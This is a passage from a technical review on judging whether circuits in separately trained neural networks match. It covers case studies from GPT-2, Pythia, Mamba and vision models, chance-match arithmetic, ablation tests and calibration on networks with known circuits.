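If the shifts φ₁ and φ₂ are equal in every neuron of a cluster, the cluster carries only the sum of the two embeddings, and the possible values of that sum fill a disc, as in the Pizza. If the shifts are independent, the cluster keeps the positions of both numbers, and the values form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case produces the circle found in the Clock.

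The researchers trained 703 networks in each of four architectures and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most. With both constant and trainable attention, the strongest responses clustered around a = b, as expected if the shifts are equal. The distributions for the two kinds of attention were about 0.02 apart on a standard measure of distance. A simpler network that adds the two embeddings without attention was about 0.10 from one and 0.12 from the other. They also examined one Pizza network and one Clock network published in the earlier study. Both contained the disc, with two directions accounting for over 99% of the variation.

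Both papers' measurements can be correct, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues mainly compare hidden layers while Zhong and colleagues compare outputs and gradients. Networks judged the same by their hidden geometry can still respond differently to small changes in their inputs. A test that compared only how the layers are connected would not have detected the disputed differences, since both networks send the embeddings through attention and one layer of neurons to the output.

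The fourth architecture learned the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count it as consistent with universality, because a linear projection can flatten the torus into the disc. This makes universality too easy to satisfy, since a linear projection can discard almost any information and can even reduce every shape to a single point.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia

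Researchers comparing language models usually start from a circuit already found in one network and look for components that play the same roles in another. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick did this for indirect object identification in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023). They used path patching to trace the behaviour in GPT-2 medium and found all the types of component that the original study had found in GPT-2 small.

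In GPT-2 small, the negative heads attend to all the names and lower their scores, which works against the right answer. But the main negative head in GPT-2 medium attends only to the second mention of the repeated name, so it lowers the score of the wrong answer. It contributed more to the result than any other head. A broad label such as "lowers the score of the name it attends to" fits the heads in both models, even though they have opposite effects on the task.

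In 2024, Tigges and colleagues made a similar comparison across Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and at many points in training. They used path patching to measure three steps:

- how much of the heads' direct effect on the answer comes from Name Mover Heads and copy suppression heads (which lower the score of a repeated token)
- how much of the influence on those heads comes from the heads that direct attention away from the repeated name
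- how much of the influence on that second group comes from heads that detect the repetition

This is close to a labelled wiring test, because each step checks a connection between two roles. The named roles' share of the influence was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the first step. The shares stayed fairly stable after the circuit had formed, even when some heads stopped performing their roles and others replaced them. However, at a share of 50%, half of the influence comes from components outside the named roles, so the test allows a lot of unexplained difference.

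An exact test would count some of these models' circuits as different. The circuit in the 160-million-parameter model lacks the duplicate-token heads that the larger models' circuits use. If each node represents a role, its graph is missing one node and at least one edge. If each node represents a single head, the graphs would differ much more.

Copy suppression heads also help in Pythia, because they lower the score of the wrong name. In this respect GPT-2 medium resembles Pythia more than it resembles GPT-2 small, whereas Congruity mostly grouped the GPT-2 models together, apart from Pythia. One exception was a higher Congruity score between GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M, which the similar behaviour of these heads might help explain.

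Larger Pythia models tended to have larger circuits. For four tasks, Tigges and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, then compared its number of nodes with the size of the model:

| Task | Correlation between model size and circuit size |
|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 0.90 |
| Indirect object identification | 0.72 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.72 |
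| Gendered pronouns | 0.60 |

Pythia has only six model sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. With so few data points, only the correlation of 0.90 would be statistically significant by the usual test. Larger models also have more heads and layers, so a larger circuit could still be a smaller share of the network.

A circuit's nodes also tended to change less from one checkpoint to the next in larger models. Node overlap doesn't measure whether the edges between those nodes were equally stable.

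The models Tigges and colleagues compared also share an architecture and training data, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. Trott's comparison of Pythia seeds holds both constant too, but the depth of previous-token heads still varied.

### Numerical comparison and code across model families

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, compared models from several families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, on a number-comparison task. The Qwen models had highly consistent circuits, in which a few attention heads wrote the relevant signal. In models from other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. The researchers conclude that similar behaviour doesn't imply a universal mechanism.

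Their comparison covers where the information appears and which components carry it, so it combines position matching with role matching. It does not rule out a shared algorithm, because one network could compare two numbers with a single head while another spreads the same calculation across several layers, much as two heads can split the job of a previous-token head. Testing for a shared algorithm would require finding out what each network computes at intermediate steps, for example whether it compares the numbers digit by digit.

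The consistency within Qwen, like Congruity's high scores within families, may come from shared training data and design rather than from the task. If models in another family are just as consistent with each other but use a different circuit, that would suggest that the training recipe matters more than the task.

*What, Where, and How* (2026) reports a similar difference in models of computer code. It looks for the same fixed set of concepts in every model, rather than extracting the circuit for one behaviour, so that the models can be compared. Code structure appears in early layers in DeepSeek and late layers in Qwen. The study also measures how much the circuits for different programming languages overlap. The same languages overlap more in each model, but the amount of overlap differs, so the models would look similar if compared by ranking and different if compared by amount.

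### Transformers and Mamba

Each layer of a Mamba model has a state instead of attention heads. The layer updates this state at every token and reads information about earlier tokens from it, rather than from the earlier positions directly. There is therefore no obvious way to pair a Mamba model's components with a transformer's.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing learned features in Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into a large number of features with only a few active at a time. They then ran both models on a million tokens and found, for each Pythia feature, the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. They repeated the search with other sets of features to find out how much of the difference came from the architecture:

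| Features compared with Pythia's | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The same Pythia model, with a newly trained autoencoder | 0.806 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random features | Below 0.196 in 99% of cases |

The controls show that most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation appears even when the autoencoders analyse the same network twice. Changing the seed lowers the average correlation by about 0.08, and changing the architecture lowers it by only another 0.04. The true effect of the architecture may be a little larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore had twice as many features to choose from.

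The result depends strongly on which units are compared. For individual neurons in the two models, the average best correlation was only 0.291. The *Practical Review* survey likewise reports that only 1–5% of neurons were universal across GPT-2 models with different random initialisations.

Simple features matched best, and those with correlations near 1 usually responded to a single token, such as a word or punctuation mark. Pythia and Mamba have the same tokenizer and training data, so any reasonable language model trained the same way might learn these features. More complex features had lower correlations, sometimes because two features responded to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it. As a result, the researchers couldn't identify any feature that belonged to only one architecture.

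They also used path patching to find Mamba's induction circuit. Suppose the text contains A followed immediately by B, and later another A. A transformer needs heads in two layers to predict B, but Mamba can do this within layer 17. A convolution over four neighbouring positions combines the information about A and B, and the layer stores the result in its state and retrieves it when A appears again.

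Mamba stores this information at the token after B, one position later than necessary. Wang and colleagues call this an "off-by-one" pattern and saw early signs of it in indirect object identification too. They don't know why it develops.

The researchers conclude that both models use the same induction algorithm, but acknowledge that they judged the circuits' similarity only qualitatively. A strict wiring test would probably classify the circuits as different. In a Mamba layer's equations, the current token passes through the convolution before it reaches the state, so with the convolution and the state as the two middle nodes, the Mamba circuit is a simple chain. It lacks the direct edge from the embedding to the induction head, which is one of the transformer circuit's four edges.

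Other comparisons of these architectures have emphasised differences. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) examined how several architectures retrieve information from a prompt in synthetic tasks and found substantive differences in mechanism that behavioural scores don't show. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) gives Mamba and transformer circuits a score of 0.78 for activation similarity, 0.57 for architectural equivalence and 0.23 for functional similarity. The circuits would therefore seem much more alike if only activations were measured than if only function were.

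### Shared features in vision models

Thasarathan and colleagues (2026) learn one set of features for two vision models. They extend cross-layer transcoders, which imitate a network's layers using sparse features that can read from one layer and write to several later ones, and call the result Universal Circuits. They train the transcoder to reproduce the models' outputs while using few features at a time.

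The researchers then prune the features separately for each model, keeping those it needs to recognise a class such as "rabbit". For each pair of models, a few hundred features typically remain in both circuits. With these features alone, each model reaches 89% to 98% of its full circuit's classification accuracy. Hundreds of other features are available to both models but remain in only one circuit, which the researchers attribute to differences in how the models weight shared concepts.

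The overlap is between features and doesn't establish that they are connected in the same way, so it is closer to matching roles than to comparing wiring. The accuracy is relative to the extracted circuit rather than the whole model, and a high percentage is more impressive if random sets of the same number of features do much worse.

Joint training may favour shared structure. If both models respond to rabbit ears in roughly similar ways, one feature that serves both incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate features, so the transcoder could merge mechanisms that differ in detail. Wang and colleagues warn of the opposite error, where joint methods of this kind can produce two different features when both models represent the same concept but respond most strongly to different examples.

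A good control would be to train the transcoder on pairs of models that should share less, such as a normal model and one trained on scrambled labels. If the shared features still accounted for most of the accuracy, the method itself would be producing much of the agreement. Researchers could also train a separate transcoder for each model and check whether the same features appear.

The strongest evidence that the correspondence is not purely an artefact comes from an intervention in which the researchers transferred a class from one model to another without training the second model further. An invented correspondence would probably not allow this, because the second model has to use the transferred features to recognise the new class. But the transfer shows only that the second model can use those features. If it had been trained on the class, it might have learned to recognise it by different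 steps.

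## How much difference to tolerate

Nobody seems to have established how many deletions or modifications a match between two circuits may contain. The cutoffs researchers have suggested were for comparisons within one network. Méloux and colleagues tentatively proposed an overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for a stable circuit, and Sun used a correlation of 0.6 to group subtasks.

A single similarity cutoff is unlikely to suit every comparison. *ASSESS* (2025) scores the similarity of formal mathematical statements, which can also have different structures but the same meaning. The best cutoff was 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.38 on another, whose statements had more varied structures.

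The evidence on chance and noise supports some rough limits on how much two circuits can differ and still match. For small circuits without role labels, even one missing edge is too many. Large, densely connected circuits can still match with several edges missing. In both cases, a missing step that the behaviour depends on rules out a match.

### Chance matches with missing edges

Take the earlier example of 12 layers of 12 heads, where pruning keeps each forward edge with a probability of 0.01. A random graph of this kind contains 0.38 exact copies of the three-node feed-forward loop on average. If a match may lack one of the three edges, every placement with at least two of them counts:

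*380,160 × (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³) = 113.*

In general, for a pattern with N placements and m edges, of which up to t may be missing,

*expected matches = N × the sum, for j from 0 to t, of C(m, j) × pᵐ⁻ʲ × (1 − p)ʲ,*

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose which j edges are missing.

A larger pattern behaves very differently. Suppose it has six heads, each in a different layer of the network (the layers need not be adjacent), and 12 of the 15 possible forward edges, including one from each head to the next. Then it has about 2.76 billion placements.

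| Pattern | Missing edges allowed | Expected chance matches |
|---|---|---|
| Loop, any heads | 0 | 0.38 |
| Loop, any heads | 1 | 113 |
| Loop, three labelled candidates per node | 0 | 0.00003 |
| Loop, three labelled candidates per node | 1 | 0.008 |
| Loop, three labelled candidates per node | 2 | 0.8 |
| Six heads and 12 edges, any heads | 5 | 0.02 |
| Six heads and 12 edges, any heads | 6 | 2.4 |

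A percentage rule would tolerate missing edges in the wrong cases. If two thirds of the edges had to match, the rule would accept the unlabelled loop with one edge missing, which has 113 chance matches, but reject the six-head pattern with five edges missing, which has 0.02 chance matches.

The tolerance also depends on what share of edges pruning keeps. If it keeps 2% instead of 1%, the six-head pattern can lose four edges before the expected count exceeds 0.05. At 5%, it can lose only two.

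These figures assume that edges are independent and equally likely, that the heads in a match are all in different layers, and that extra edges don't disqualify a match. The last assumption makes little difference here, because 97% of the time a random graph would lack all three edges absent from the six-head pattern. The layer assumption matters slightly more, because two heads could be in the same layer if the edge between them may be missing, which would add about 10 matches to the 113. Near-copies tend to overlap, so an expected count of 2.4 doesn't mean that most random graphs contain one.

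Allowing a node's role to change mainly increases the number of candidates. In the labelled loop with one missing edge, letting one node be any of 48 heads instead of three raises the expected count from 0.008 to 0.13.

The least realistic assumption is that all edges are equally likely to be present. In the earlier induction example, pruning kept 20% of the edges that touch the embedding or the output but only 1% of those between heads, which gave an expected 0.76 copies by chance. Allowing one missing edge raises this to 85, but if labels leave three candidates for each head, the expected number is only 0.08, even with one edge allowed to be missing. Nearly nine in ten of these near-matches lack the edge that carries the tags from the previous-token head to the induction head.

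### Finding room for a cutoff

A workable procedure has to deal with noise, chance and function together:

1. Extract the circuit several times from each network and measure how far apart the results are.
2. Run the same matching procedure on suitable random circuits and on circuits for other tasks.
3. Look for a cutoff above the noise floor and below the distances to the random and other-task circuits.
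4. Use ablation to find out whether the tolerated differences matter for the behaviour.
5. Test the whole procedure on networks built to share or not share an algorithm.
6. Report the result over a range of cutoffs.

The first step needs only a few repetitions, but they can take a lot of compute. Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting the small differences between their word-frequency conditions takes two to five extractions per condition. Their full extraction pipeline, with three extractions per condition, took about 736 GPU-hours.

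*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) shows how to turn such repetitions into a threshold. It retrains an autoencoder with five seeds and calculates the standard deviation, s, of the scores. The difference between two single scores has twice the variance of one score, so with five seeds it should exceed about 3.9s to be significant at the 95% level. This threshold was 0.008 on one benchmark and 0.09 on another, so a difference of 0.005 would be uninformative even on the first.

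The same calculation would be too optimistic for circuit overlap if it treated pairs of extractions as independent. Three extractions give three pairs, but each circuit appears in two of them. Resampling whole extractions is safer than resampling individual pairs.

Sometimes no useful cutoff exists. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits that two attribution methods found for the same task overlapped less than circuits that one method found for different tasks. Any cutoff loose enough to match the two methods' circuits for the same task would also match most pairs of circuits for different tasks. Using one method throughout avoids this problem but makes the conclusion depend on that method, and the two methods' component scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

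Even with one method, the gap can be narrow. In Sheng and Fu's sparse checkpoint, repeated extractions overlapped barely more than random sets. When the ranges are this close or overlap, changing the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases another. Researchers then can't tell from structure whether the circuits match, so they have to rely on functional tests or find a better way to extract them.

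### Pricing each difference by its causal effect

The costs in graph edit distance are typically user-defined, as *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) notes, so a researcher can set them according to how much the behaviour depends on each edge. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) does something similar with attribution weights. If w_A(e) and w_B(e) are the weights of edge e in two circuits, its edit distance is

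*d(A, B) = the sum of |w_A(e) − w_B(e)| / the sum of max(w_A(e), w_B(e)),*

where both sums cover every edge in either circuit. (The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

Suppose all four edges of the induction circuit have weight 1. Adding a spare previous-token head whose two edges each have weight 0.05 gives a weighted Jaccard distance of 0.1/4.1, or about 0.02. Losing the edge that carries the tags gives 1/4, or 0.25. Unweighted Jaccard distance wrongly ranks the spare head as the larger difference, at 0.33 compared with 0.25 for the lost edge.

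This works only if the weights are accurate, and ablating one edge at a time can make them very inaccurate. If either previous-token head is sufficient by itself, ablating an edge through one of them does almost nothing because the other compensates. The edges through both heads then have weights near zero, while the corresponding edges in the network with one head have weights of 1. The distance becomes 2/4, so the harmless spare head once again looks like a larger change than the lost step.

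The paper also defines an optimal-transport distance, which measures how much weight has to move between edges, and how far, to turn one circuit into the other. The distance between two edges can depend on their layers, heads and types. For separately trained networks, roles would make more sense than head numbers. Moving weight from one previous-token head to another would then add little to the total, but this wouldn't recover weight that single ablations had failed to detect.

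Senthil Kumar's results suggest that this problem is common. He switched off the edges of his condensed circuits one at a time. The median share of edges whose removal lowered accuracy by at least five percentage points was only 2.5% to 15%, depending on the task. In circuits of matched accuracy from the original networks, the median was zero. Yet removing a whole condensed circuit for indirect object identification lowered median accuracy from 0.99 to 0.52, close to chance, while removing the same number of random edges left it at 0.98. Adding up single-edge effects would make nearly every deletion look harmless, even if the deletions together destroyed the behaviour.

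Ablating pairs helps to separate redundant copies from necessary steps:

| Ablating either one alone | Ablating both | Likely explanation | What a match can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loss | Large loss | Redundant copies | One missing copy |
| Partial loss | About the sum of the two | A split role | One component that does both parts |
| Large loss | About the same loss | Successive steps | Neither missing |
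| Small loss | Small loss | No role, or another backup | Both missing, if there is no other backup |

Senthil Kumar ablated every pair of edges in 48 runs, a total of 169,476 ablations. Every circuit contained at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the two edges' separate effects. The matched circuits from the original networks would have needed a median of 55 times as many pair ablations, so in practice researchers would have to limit testing to pairs that look like copies.

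In GPT-2, Senthil Kumar's condensed circuit for indirect object identification kept all three primary Name Mover Heads but dropped three of the eight backup heads. A missing backup head is a small difference if the claim is about how two networks normally do the task, but a large one if the claim is that they respond alike to damage.

When two circuits differ in many places, researchers can test all the differences at once. They can ablate only the unmatched edges, but this tends to underestimate those edges' importance because other routes can compensate. They can also keep only the matched edges and ablate everything else, which tends to overestimate the importance of the unmatched ones. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the edges shared by all five word-frequency conditions did poorly alone, although the complete circuits worked about equally well. The unmatched edges are probably safe to tolerate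 if performance drops only a little in both tests, but not if it drops a lot in both.

The type of ablation can also change the measured effect of an edit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits did slightly better with added edges from the same frequency condition than with edges from another. The difference disappeared when they ablated with zeros, but the three largest models performed near chance under that ablation, leaving little accuracy to compare. Researchers should check that the network can still do the task under the chosen ablation before using it to measure the effect of edits.

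Ablation in one network can't explain every difference between two circuits. Suppose network A fails at induction without the edge that carries the tags, but the circuit extracted from network B has no such edge and B still succeeds. Either the extraction missed B's edge or B gets the information another way, and finding out which requires examining B. If B calculates positions instead of using tags, the missing edge reflects a different algorithm.

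### Calibrating on networks with known circuits

The best way to test a cutoff is to apply it to networks whose algorithms are known. Tracr produces such networks by compiling programs written in RASP, a programming language designed for transformers, into working transformers. But these networks are unusual because most of their weights and activations are zero and no two features share the same directions in a layer.

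Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more realistic controls in *InterpBench* by training 85 small transformers to implement circuits from Tracr programs and another to implement a simplified circuit for indirect object identification.

Their training method assigns each component of the known circuit to a component of the new transformer. It then replaces activations in both with values from another input and penalises the new transformer if its output differs from the known circuit's. A second penalty applies if replacing the activation of a component outside the circuit changes the answer. Without this penalty, components outside the circuit often affected the output. The researchers trained the main models until they passed both kinds of test on every validation example.

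The method assigns heads at random within each layer. If we train several transformers on the same program with different assignments, corresponding heads will have different indices, but we will know the correct pairing. A matching procedure should find that pairing and classify the circuits as the same.

The matching procedure also has to reject networks that use different algorithms. Networks trained on different tasks are too easy a test, because the procedure could tell them apart by their behaviour. The permutation-detection networks in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* are better controls, since they all solve the same task using one of six known algorithms, with 100 variants of each.

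Researchers should choose the cutoff on some algorithms and measure its errors on others, and the test should cover the whole process of extraction, pairing and scoring. They also need enough test pairs, because even if none of 60 independent pairs with different algorithms matches by mistake, the true rate of false matches could still be about 5%. Pairs that share a network are not independent, so 60 pairs drawn from a dozen networks would give weaker evidence.

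A cutoff calibrated this way may be too strict for ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues map each layer of the Tracr network to the same layer of the new one, so two copies of a circuit have more similar layouts than circuits in separately trained networks usually do. Researchers could add variants with spare heads, split roles or pass-through steps and check whether they still count as matches under the cutoff.

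The controls aren't perfect either. Replacing a component's activations with their mean changed the output only if the component was in the circuit, but replacing them with zero (zero ablation) also had effects outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits "are not entirely true", although they add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The trained models also had very small gradients, which might explain why basic attribution patching performed poorly on them. A procedure that relies on attribution patching could therefore look worse on these models than on an ordinary network.

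Each model is also very small and performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues argue that methods that fail to find accurate circuits in such simple models won't give faithful results in the best language models. If they are right, failing calibration can be a good reason to reject a cutoff, but passing doesn't show that the cutoff will work on GPT-2.

### Reporting more than one cutoff

Researchers first choose a cutoff for which edges belong to each circuit, then another for how much the circuits may differ and still match. Both affect the result, so researchers who vary only the second may miss that a conclusion depends on the first.

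Bayat Makou and colleagues moved their pruning threshold one step in each direction, which changed the size of the circuits by a factor of about two to three. The share of the benefit from added edges that carried over to other word-frequency conditions changed by at most 5.5 percentage points. Their conclusion about function was therefore fairly stable, but a tolerance of, say, 20 edges would be a quite different fraction of the circuit at each threshold.

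In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, agreement depended heavily on how many examples a component had to appear in. With one attribution method, components present in at least 85% of examples made up an average of 60.8% of each example's circuit. The average fell to 38.5% when components had to appear in every example.

A useful report would show whether two circuits match at each combination of cutoffs, and how often random circuits match at the same cutoffs. If the real circuits match over a wide range of cutoffs where random ones rarely do, the exact choice matters little. If they match at only one combination, the researchers should say whether they chose it before seeing the comparison.

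### Chains of small differences

Approximate sameness is not transitive. If circuit A matches B and B matches C, A may still not match C, so a chain of small tolerated differences can link circuits that are not alike.

Suppose a match allows one edit. Adding an edge from the previous-token head to the output turns the induction circuit into a second circuit that still does induction. Removing the edge that carries the tags then gives a third circuit, which can't do induction. The second circuit still matches both of the others, because it differs from each by one edit.

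Edit distance with symmetric costs does limit how fast this can happen, since the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The same rule holds for Jaccard distance (one minus the overlap). If neighbouring circuits overlap by 0.8, circuits two links apart must overlap by at least 0.6, and circuits four links apart by at least 0.2. From five links on, the rule no longer guarantees any overlap.

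Weighting each difference by its causal effect on behaviour would break the first chain, because losing the tags destroys the behaviour. But it doesn't solve the problem in general. One network might do induction with tags, another by arithmetic on positions, and a third might have both routes, either of which is enough. Removing one route from the third network does no harm, so it matches each of the others with almost no penalty, even though those two use different algorithms.

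A researcher could catch this by also ablating the matched route. The network with only one route would then stop doing induction, while the network with both would continue. But the test would also flag a harmless spare head as a difference, unless the researcher counted the spare as part of the match.

Within Qwen2.5-7B, entity-binding circuits change gradually from one position to the next. The overlap was at least 0.60 between circuits for neighbouring positions but only 0.41 between those for the first and eighth. A cutoff of 0.6 would link all eight circuits through their neighbours, although the circuit for the first position performed poorly on questions about the eighth.

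Chains of matches could also join whole families of models. Congruity was generally low between GPT-2 and Pythia models but higher for two pairs. If the cutoff were low enough to accept those two pairs, grouping all models connected by a chain of matches could put both families in one group.

Requiring every pair in a group to match is safer, but it takes more comparisons (45 for ten networks, instead of nine for a chain). The groups also may not be unique, because a network in the middle could belong to either of two groups. Comparing every network with one reference circuit takes only nine comparisons for ten networks, but two networks that each match the reference may still differ from each other by up to twice the tolerance.
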